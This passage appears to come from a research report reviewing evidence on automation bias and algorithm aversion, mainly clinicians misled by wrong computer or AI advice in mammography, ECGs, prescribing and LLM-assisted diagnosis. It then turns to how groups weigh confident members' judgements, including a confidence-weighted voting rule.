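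The three explanations for deference fit into this calculation. Checking takes effort, which people want to save. People who credit the machine with superior ability assume it is unlikely to be wrong. Handing over responsibility reduces the share of the loss from an error that a person expects to bear. Suppose an employee would bear only 30 of the 100 units of loss. A check is then worth 1.6 units to the employee but 5.4 to everyone affected. If the check takes 3 units of effort, skipping it is in the employee's interest but not the employer's.

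*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison doesn't show whether motivation or knowledge made the difference.

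The defence fails when contrary evidence takes little or no effort to see. If a check takes no effort, any chance of catching an error justifies it. A pilot can look at an engine gauge in a second or two, and needlessly shutting down an engine could do far more harm than that delay. A low error rate also doesn't excuse someone who has already noticed a conflict, because the 6% error rate is an average over all occasions. A fire warning is much more likely to be false when five other indicators look normal.

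It also fails to explain people who believe that a machine is often wrong and still don't check it. Skitka's students underrated their aid so much that, by their own estimate, a check was worth about three times as much as the true error rate implied. They may not have bothered because they earned course credit whether or not they made mistakes. But that doesn't explain the students in the life-support task who opened every reading. They did all the work of checking but gained nothing from it because they didn't take in what they saw.

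### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also make the opposite mistake and avoid algorithms they should follow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this in a 2015 paper, *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm aversion more broadly, as resisting algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement. People who show the reverse tendency, called algorithm appreciation, are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a person.

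*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public, and found that aversion to AI advice was a more common error than deference to it. The public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting incorrect advice but showed no similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

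That does not make aversion the bigger problem in general. The study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, including ordinary stubbornness, and people tend to stay close to their first answer whether the advice comes from a machine or a human. It also left out omission errors, where people have nothing to reject.

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that people's preference for AI depends heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies and found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need a personal touch. When either condition was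 missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task for which people favour AI. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer, although it does so at least as well as people, because they want to be treated as individuals.

Much of this research measures whom people would rather rely on, which doesn't show whether they will check what they are told. Someone who dislikes a machine but has to work with it can still fail to look at the gauges. Prior beliefs matter too. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes teachers who resisted AI recommendations that contradicted their beliefs about their students, and medical professionals who favoured output that matched their own judgement. Experts like these might reject a machine that is right and then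 follow one that is wrong because it repeats their own mistake.

People who see a machine fail may keep using it but check it more. In the second life-support experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among those who then worked a long session, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept using the aid but opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen it fail, and they went on checking even as their trust recovered. Across all the groups, two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

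A long run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless, although Manzey and colleagues had also expected it to. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. The groups were small and worked for only a couple of hours, so the experiment cannot rule out a habit that takes months to form, but it supports the idea that a failure makes people careful more than the idea that success steadily makes them careless.

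Whether people reject a machine or follow it probably also depends on when they form their own view. In most experiments on advice, participants have already given an answer and must be persuaded to change it. An operator monitoring a cockpit or control room often has no answer until the aid supplies one, and may not realise a decision is needed if the aid gives no alert.

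## How often does wrong computer advice mislead clinicians?

In most experiments where clinicians consult a computer, they change a right answer to a wrong one in about 5% to 11% of cases. Like the pathologists' 7%, that is a share of all cases, including those in which the computer was right. When the computer is wrong and the clinician would have been right alone, the clinician switches to a wrong answer in between a sixth and a half of cases, depending on the study.

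### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

The best-known early evidence comes from breast screening in England. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a computer-aided detection (CAD) program, which marks areas of a mammogram that may need a closer look. Twenty film readers, who decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, used it on 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose cases so that the program missed 20 of the cancers, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in 9. The readers knew the program from an earlier trial, where it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them it would now do worse.

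The readers recalled only 21% of the cancers the program left unmarked. The researchers then showed the same films to 19 other readers, without the program, to find out whether these cancers were hard to see. Those readers recalled 46% of them.

| Correct decisions | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
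| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the program recalled fewer women in every row, including those whose cancers it marked correctly. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the program and 54% without it, but that comparison involves only five cancers.

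AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with it.

Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at those cancers slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That small change seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested that a reader may instead notice a faint abnormality but dismiss it because the program hasn't marked it. The reader would then be using the program to judge whether something is cancer, although its designers meant it only to help find things worth examining.

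Chen's readers also got better at clearing healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked (39% correct, up from 21%), so they were not simply obeying it. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. But the readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would have reduced both detections and false alarms. A group that read the films twice without the tool would have helped to separate these explanations.

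### What the reviews' percentages count

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed four medical studies that reported negative consultations. These made up 6% of all cases in Friedman (1999), 7% in Westbrook (2005), 8% in Berner (2003) and 11% in McKibbon (2006). None of the studies controlled for people changing their minds without being misled. In McKibbon's study, clinicians looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, so some may have misread good information.

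In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study published in October 2026, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images, each before and after seeing an AI program's suggestion. They changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those cases the program had agreed with the clinician's first answer, so at most 13 of the changes can have been deference to wrong advice.

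Goddard also ran an experiment that gives a better idea of how easily clinicians give way. Twenty-six GPs each wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, then saw computer advice and could change their answers. The advice was right 70% of the time. The GPs had been right in 50.4% of cases before the advice, and they switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of cases. That share is the product of three things:

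share of cases overturned = chance the advice is wrong × chance the clinician is right alone × chance the clinician gives way

Here 0.052 = 0.30 × 0.504 × 0.34, so GPs who were initially right followed wrong advice about 34% of the time. This assumes that GPs were equally accurate before receiving right or wrong advice, and that all the harmful switches followed wrong advice. The same calculation for the 13.1% of cases that advice corrected shows that GPs who were initially wrong followed right advice about 38% of the time. They were thus only slightly more likely to follow right advice when they were wrong than wrong advice when they were right, although this comparison is based on only about 27 harmful switches.

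In the ear study, clinicians who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion ended up wrong at least 28% of the time. So groups of clinicians can give way to wrong advice at similar rates but have very different rates of negative consultation. If the GPs' aid had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and they had given way just as often, it would have overturned under 1% of their answers. But they might have checked a more reliable aid less and given way more often.

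The reviews' other well-known figure, a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision, compares clinicians who had misleading computer output with clinicians who had none. Goddard pooled four studies, in which clinicians with the misleading output made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%) and those without it 172 times out of 407 (42%). The 26% is the relative increase after weighting the studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. In absolute terms, wrong advice added about 12 wrong decisions per 100, so clinicians got about a fifth fewer decisions right than they would have without it.

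Three of the four studies examined computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The fourth compared nurses using computer-generated drug orders with nurses using handwritten ones, and counted the medication errors each group missed. That study doesn't really test wrong advice, but leaving it out barely changes the percentages. A bigger weakness is that the analysis treats each decision as if it came from a different person. In one study, 30 physicians made 360 of the decisions, so the interval is probably too narrow.

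These errors can affect treatment. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need.

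Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found 40 suitable studies. Only six were in health care, and few of the 40 tested automation bias against a control condition. Lyell and Coiera found the bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the computer's answer was complicated to check. Researchers in aviation and similar fields had mostly believed that it appears only when people do several tasks at once.

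### Does experience protect clinicians?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories that determine what happens to a patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

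| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. These radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average. They resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced radiologists did, especially when the suggested category was too high.

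The fall from 80% to 20% is the difference between scores with right advice and scores with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had nobody read the mammograms alone, so the study can't show how much of that fall was harm done by wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% without help, right advice raised their score by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. At the 30% error rate in the main set, they scored about 62% overall, so the system may have helped or harmed them on balance. The suggestions also came from the researchers, not from a working product. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice.

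Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI program. When the program raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated scans "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 ratings, compared with 19 without the program. Moderately experienced readers did so 14 times with the program and 18 without it, while very experienced readers did so 19 times in both cases.

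That study shows that experts can resist false alarms, which may be easier than noticing what an aid has missed, because a false mark gives them a particular spot to judge. The professional film readers in both breast-screening studies did much worse on the cancers that their programs missed.

Experienced clinicians may also benefit less from an aid than novices, according to a review of 45 studies summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), though results varied. The review also found that clinicians may trust wrong suggestions too much when the AI gives reasons for them. Clinical training seems to reduce that danger. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an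 AI tool for skin conditions, which gave explanations in plain language. Persuasive explanations made members of the public trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, though still present, in people with clinical training.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Most of these aids mark an image or suggest a category, but a language model can generate an argument for a diagnosis. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when that argument is wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

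Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could see the original recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

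Three physicians scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

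The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Since about 30% of participants didn't consult the advice, the gap among those who did may have been larger.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether physicians do better or worse with AI than without it. If they would have scored 75% alone, the flawed advice did almost no harm, and the gap between the groups is mostly the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85% alone, the flawed advice caused the whole gap. An earlier trial, described in HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, compared physicians with and without a language model in late 2023 and found no improvement. If good advice did as little for the physicians in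 Pakistan, flawed advice caused most of the gap, but the two trials used different doctors and cases.

The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because everyone had it. It shows only that a large effect remained after the training. (A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, later tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.) The researchers chose the error rate, so the results don't measure how often GPT-4o gives bad advice.

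### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias, because wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician who reads a specialist's mistaken note may also reach the wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from, so their trial cannot show whether wrong advice misleads clinicians more when it comes from a computer.

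To test whether physicians defer to machines more than to colleagues, an experiment could give them identical advice, some right and some wrong, and tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. A further group would get no advice, to separate the harm done by wrong advice from the benefit lost by not getting right advice. If wrong advice did more harm under the AI label, part of that harm would come from deference to machines in particular. Equal harm would suggest no such deference. It would also help to record which other sources the physicians consulted.

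In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy under both labels. The researchers conclude in a Springer Nature Communities post, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. The study used only eight cases and overrepresented less experienced physicians. A randomised study of internal medicine faculty also found that the perceived source of advice mattered little. Faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026).

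This evidence favours the objection. It suggests that a measure aimed only at people's trust in machines could miss much of the problem, though the harm is no smaller. Doctors who defer equally to both sources could still show automation bias as defined here, because they could rely on either a computer or a colleague instead of checking.

### Trusting a label after seeing the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians who follow wrong advice learn from what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether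 the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because both groups responded identically.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "low-sensitivity" patients. At those rates, about 14 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients would recover on average, compared with 21 if the physician had treated them all. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51.0 for the "low-sensitivity" group. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

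In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero in both cases. An average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, so physicians had evidence that the drug wasn't helping.

The ratings hardly changed between the experiments, although the drug worked in one and was useless in the other. Physicians may have been judging it by how many treated patients recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, without comparing them with untreated patients. This general mistake about cause and effect would happen without any AI, but the classification probably added the gap of about 20 points between two groups of patients who were actually the same.

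It is less clear whether the AI label itself mattered. Every physician was told that an AI had classified the patients, so none saw the same categories attributed to another source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without presenting the classification as AI-based. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow it significantly more.

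The physicians could also justify trusting the AI for the first few patients. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons are a weaker defence of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Harm from wrong advice against gains from right advice

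Several studies counted both the answers that advice corrected and those that it spoiled. The table gives each as a share of all decisions.

| Study | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, diagnosis (1999) | 12% | 6% |
| Goddard, prescribing (2012) | 13.1% | 5.2% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells (2026) | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis*, ear disease (2026) | 29.5% | 3.5% |

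Advice did more good than harm in three of the four studies. The exception was the experiment with pathologists, who made some of their judgements under a time limit.

The ear study has by far the best ratio, with 384 answers corrected and 46 spoiled, because the program was usually right when it disagreed with a clinician. Clinicians ended up with a wrong diagnosis in 16 of the 395 disagreements where they accepted its suggestion, compared with 71 of the 104 where they rejected it. The program may also have been wrong in some of those 71, but these clinicians probably lost more right answers by rejecting its suggestions than by accepting them. Otology professors accepted its suggestions less often than junior residents did (66% against 80%), and they were still wrong more than half the time when they rejected one.

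Wrong advice can also do more harm than right advice does good. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a 2021 study of antidepressant choices, found that clinicians matched the experts' choice 35.7% of the time without advice. Right advice raised this to 38.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered it to 29.9%, a drop about twice as large as the gain from right advice. At those rates, an aid would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid making clinicians' choices worse overall, whereas the radiography aid described earlier needed to be right only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

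## Why do groups follow confident people, and are those people right?

People follow confident speakers because confidence is often the best available sign of who knows more. It is fairly reliable on ordinary questions, but it fails when a question misleads most people or when a speaker sounds sure out of habit. In group discussions, the most confident member gets their way more often than not, but far from always.

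### Why confidence can be worth following

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. One has heard from her sister that the first is much better, while the other knows nothing about either. She will probably state her preference more firmly, and he does well to follow her choice even if she never mentions her sister. The confidence heuristic works here because people tend to sound surer when they know more, and because the friends want the same thing. A used-car dealer may also know more than his customer, but he wants to sell the car whatever its condition, so the customer has good reason to discount his confidence.

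Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995, showed mathematically that it lets people with shared interests exchange information efficiently. It is most useful when the information is hard to put into words, as when someone recognises a face but can't say why.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea in real conversations. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, as if from an eyewitness, and could not see their partner's. On most trials, one student's likeness was good and the other's did not closely resemble any of the photographs. They talked for up to two minutes, and then each wrote down an answer. Both earned 40p if they chose the right face, 20p if they chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed.

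Pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of trials and on a wrong one in 32%, and they disagreed in the other 7%. People who judged the same likenesses alone chose the right face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% with a poor one. After talking to a partner, students chose it 66% of the time with a good likeness and 60% with a poor one. Discussion therefore raised accuracy by about 53 points for students with a poor likeness and lowered it by about seven for those with a good one, because some of them let a partner talk them out of the right answer.

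In the next two experiments, students judged which of two simple shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner's target nearly matched one of the shapes, while the other's was midway between them in size. The better-informed partner's answer prevailed on 86% of trials among 82 students and on 85% among another 78. In the group of 78, some pairs talked face to face and others used instant messages, with almost the same results. Tone of voice and facial expression may therefore matter less than one might expect.

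Answering first seemed to matter more. In the last experiment, the better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who answered first more often also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong (correlation of 0.40) or weak (0.43).

The 86% overstates how much persuasion occurred. With only two shapes to choose from, people with poor evidence picked the right one 53% of the time on their own. The faces give a cleaner measure because poorly informed students started at only 7% and rose to 60%. The payments also rewarded agreement, even on a wrong answer, so a student with poor evidence had nothing to gain by disagreeing.

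Another limitation is that Pulford and colleagues varied how much each partner knew, not how confident each one sounded. A student with a good likeness of the suspect could also persuade a partner by describing details, such as the suspect's ears. The experiments show that the better-informed person usually prevails when two people share the same interests, but not how much confidence alone contributed.

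### When the most confident member is wrong

To separate confidence from knowledge, researchers can record each person's answer and confidence before the group meets, then look at the cases where the surest person was wrong. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, did this with six types of multiple-choice question, ranging from maths problems with provable answers to matters of opinion. People answered alone and then in groups of two or five. The table, based on the account in Wesson (2005), *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, shows how often groups chose their most confident member's answer.

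| Questions | Pairs | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 57% |
| Difficult maths | 88% | 70% |
| Analogies | 72% | 58% |
| Opinions | 67% | 50% |
| Most confident member right | 89% | 85% |
| Most confident member wrong | 62% | 40% |

Confident members had the most influence on maths problems, probably because they could often back up their answers with a proof. Being right therefore explains part of their influence, but not all, since the more confident member of a pair still prevailed 62% of the time when wrong. Groups of five resisted wrong answers better than pairs did, perhaps because more people could notice the mistake or outvote it. If these figures include questions on which members already agreed, they overstate how often confidence settled a dispute.

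If all the rows cover the same questions, the figures also imply that the most confident member was right only about 37% of the time in pairs (0.37 × 89 + 0.63 × 62 = 72) and 38% in groups of five. The questions were evidently hard, and the other members may have been right even less often.

People who form an opinion before hearing anyone else's are somewhat less likely to defer to a confident voice. Wesson describes an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley (1995) in which people made decisions with the help of advisers. They followed the most confident adviser 63% of the time if they had already given their own answer, and 71% if the advice came first. When they had only the advice to go on, they followed the most confident adviser 90% of the time. Agreement between advisers mattered even more than confidence. People tended to go along with a shared answer even when the advisers were so unsure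 that they were plainly guessing.

### Questions that mislead most people

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs judge which of two brief displays contained an odd item, and the partners talked whenever they disagreed. Pairs whose members were about equally good at the task did better together than their better member did alone, even when nobody told them which answers were right. Bahrami and colleagues attribute this to partners sharing how confident they were, which lets a pair go with whoever saw more clearly on that occasion.

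In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) obtained the same benefit without any conversation. He had 38 people do this task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He then formed simulated pairs and took the more confident member's answer, after adjusting for some people generally giving higher ratings. These pairs were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member alone. Taking the most confident person's answer from groups of three raised the figure to 71.9%.

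Koriat then ran the same simulation on tasks that included misleading items, on which most people chose the wrong answer. People judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. The table shows how often each member of the simulated pairs was right. The "better" member is the one who scored higher on the whole task, though that person sometimes did worse on one kind of item.

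| Items | Better member | Worse member | More confident | Less confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 80.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Koriat argues that people become confident when the clues that come to mind all point to the same answer, and that people with similar experience draw on similar clues. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, and it indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is correct. When asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, many people choose Sydney, and when two people disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

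How much this matters depends on how common misleading questions are. On the lines, following the more confident member instead of the better one gained 3.5 points where most people were right and lost 7.9 where most were wrong. At those rates, following the more confident member would help overall unless more than about 30% of the questions were misleading. For the shapes, the threshold is about 37%. Psychologist Ralph Hertwig points out in Science News' *Two heads sometimes better than one* that experimenters often pick questions on which ordinary experience misleads people, so such questions are probably less common in everyday life. They may be more common in unfamiliar situations, where ordinary experience is a poor guide.

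The same article raises the possibility that groups should follow their least confident member when they can't trust common knowledge. Koriat's own results are evidence against this, because even on the misleading items the less confident member was right only about a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Unlike simulated pairs, real pairs can discuss their answers, which might expose a popular mistake. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 80 real pairs. Forty pairs judged lines, and 40 judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although many people believe it. Each person answered alone, then the pair discussed the question and agreed on an answer. Discussion improved the answers where most people were right and made them worse where most were wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, from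 57.7% alone to 57.2% together on the lines and from 64.4% to 66.2% on the geography.

Discussion pushed people towards the popular answer more strongly than Koriat's rule of picking the more confident member did. Yet when partners disagreed, pairs chose the more confident partner's answer only 58% of the time on the line task and 65% on the geography task, so confidence alone can't explain the effect. Koriat suggests that exchanging arguments may have contributed, which makes sense if people can offer more arguments for a popular answer, whether or not it is correct.

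Talking also made people surer of their mistakes. When pairs settled on a wrong answer to a misleading line problem, the partners' average confidence rose from 72% before talking to 80% afterwards. Anyone who took their agreement or rising confidence as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

Discussion does better than simply following the most confident person when someone can demonstrate the answer. Koriat cites a 2014 study by Trouche, Sander and Mercier in which groups working on reasoning problems tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when another member was surer of a wrong one. Discussion can also do better on some visual tasks. *Does interaction matter?* tested whether following the more confident person could replace conversation, and Koriat reports that pairs who talked were more accurate than that rule predicted.

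### How much should a confident vote count?

When two people disagree, they can only choose whether to follow the more confident one, but in a group of three, two unsure people may together outweigh a confident one. We can use probability theory to calculate when they should.

Suppose one group member is 90% sure the answer is yes, and two others are each 70% sure it is no. Assume both answers start out equally likely, everyone is calibrated, and their errors are independent. If yes is right, the chance of getting these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If no is right, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Yes therefore has a 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049) = 62% chance of being right, so the group should choose yes despite the majority.

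The same reasoning gives a voting rule for a group of any size. Each vote gets a weight that depends on p, the chance that the voter is right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side. In the example, yes has a weight of about 2.2 and the two no votes together have about 1.7. A vote at 50% is a guess, so its weight is zero. A vote at 99% has a weight of 4.6, more than twice that of a vote at 90%, so someone who exaggerates their confidence near the top of the scale can badly distort the group's decision.

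The rule uses each voter's actual chance of being right, but a group usually hears only how sure each voter claims to be. The same three votes can mean different things depending on how accurate the voters are.

| What is true of the three members | Chance that yes is right |
|---|---|
| All are calibrated and independent | 62% |
| The "90%" member is really right 70% of the time | 30% |
| All are calibrated, but the two who say no rely entirely on the same information | 79% |

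The group should follow the confident member over the other two only if that member is actually right more than about 84% of the time. Six points of overconfidence is enough to make the group's decision wrong on balance. As the last row shows, a group can also give a majority too much weight. Two people who have read the same report and drawn the same conclusion from it provide no more evidence than one of them.

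An experiment compared this rule with the decisions of seven groups of three students. Each student saw a rapid stream of 11 to 13 red and blue discs and judged whether it came from a fair coin or one that favoured red. The students in a group saw different streams from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. They recorded their answers and confidence, then talked and agreed on a joint answer. The researchers designed some trials so that one student with strong evidence ought to outweigh two who were almost guessing.

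The real groups chose the answer that the evidence favoured on 76.2% of trials. Simulated groups that applied the weighted rule to the students' own ratings scored the same, while simulated groups that only counted votes scored 66.7%. The real groups clearly took confidence into account in their discussions.

They also seemed to treat members more equally than the rule recommends. The researchers modelled this by raising each weight to a power, where 1 reproduces the rule and 0 gives every vote the same weight. The average power across the seven groups was 0.67. In the earlier example, a group using that power would narrowly side with the two members who say no, although yes has a 62% chance of being right. This would be a mistake if the confident member were calibrated, but the better choice if that member were really right only 70% of the time.

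Seven groups are too few to be sure of this tendency, and a version of the model with the power fixed at 1 fitted the data about as well after a penalty for extra complexity. The task also suited the rule unusually well because the students' confidence tracked the strength of their evidence. Cases in which everyone was confidently wrong were too rare to study.

### Partners who drift towards each other's confidence

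Weighting votes by confidence works only if one person's "90%" means the same as another's. Some people report high confidence in everything, and without an adjustment they would win most disagreements. People who work together adjust by moving towards each other's level of confidence, which researchers call confidence matching.

*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which paired participants saw each other's confidence ratings, and a computer took the more confident partner's answer as the pair's. The partners' ratings became more alike over time. This convergence worked well for partners of similar ability, because it removed differences in confidence that came only from habit. It worked less well when one partner was better, because the difference in confidence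 then carried useful information.

When two people sound equally confident, the pair can do worse than its better member. Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. If both come to sound 75% sure of everything, the pair can settle disagreements only by chance. They will both be right 54% of the time and will disagree 42% of the time. They will pick the right answer in half of those disagreements, so the pair will be right 75% of the time, while the better partner alone would have been right 90% of the time. This may help explain why Bahrami and colleagues found that pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member, even though they could talk.

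Blanchard and colleagues studied confidence matching in 105 pairs of students who answered general-knowledge questions over video calls. In one condition, each student saw the partner's answer and confidence rating, then answered again alone. In the other, the two discussed the question and agreed on an answer. Confidence levels converged quickly in both conditions, but greater convergence went with larger gains in accuracy only when partners could not talk. Pairs who talked gained the most accuracy overall, so their gains probably came from something other than convergence, such as hearing each other's reasons.

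The accuracy results need some caution. Each test had only ten usable questions and measured accuracy rather unreliably. The silent condition also always came before the discussion, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

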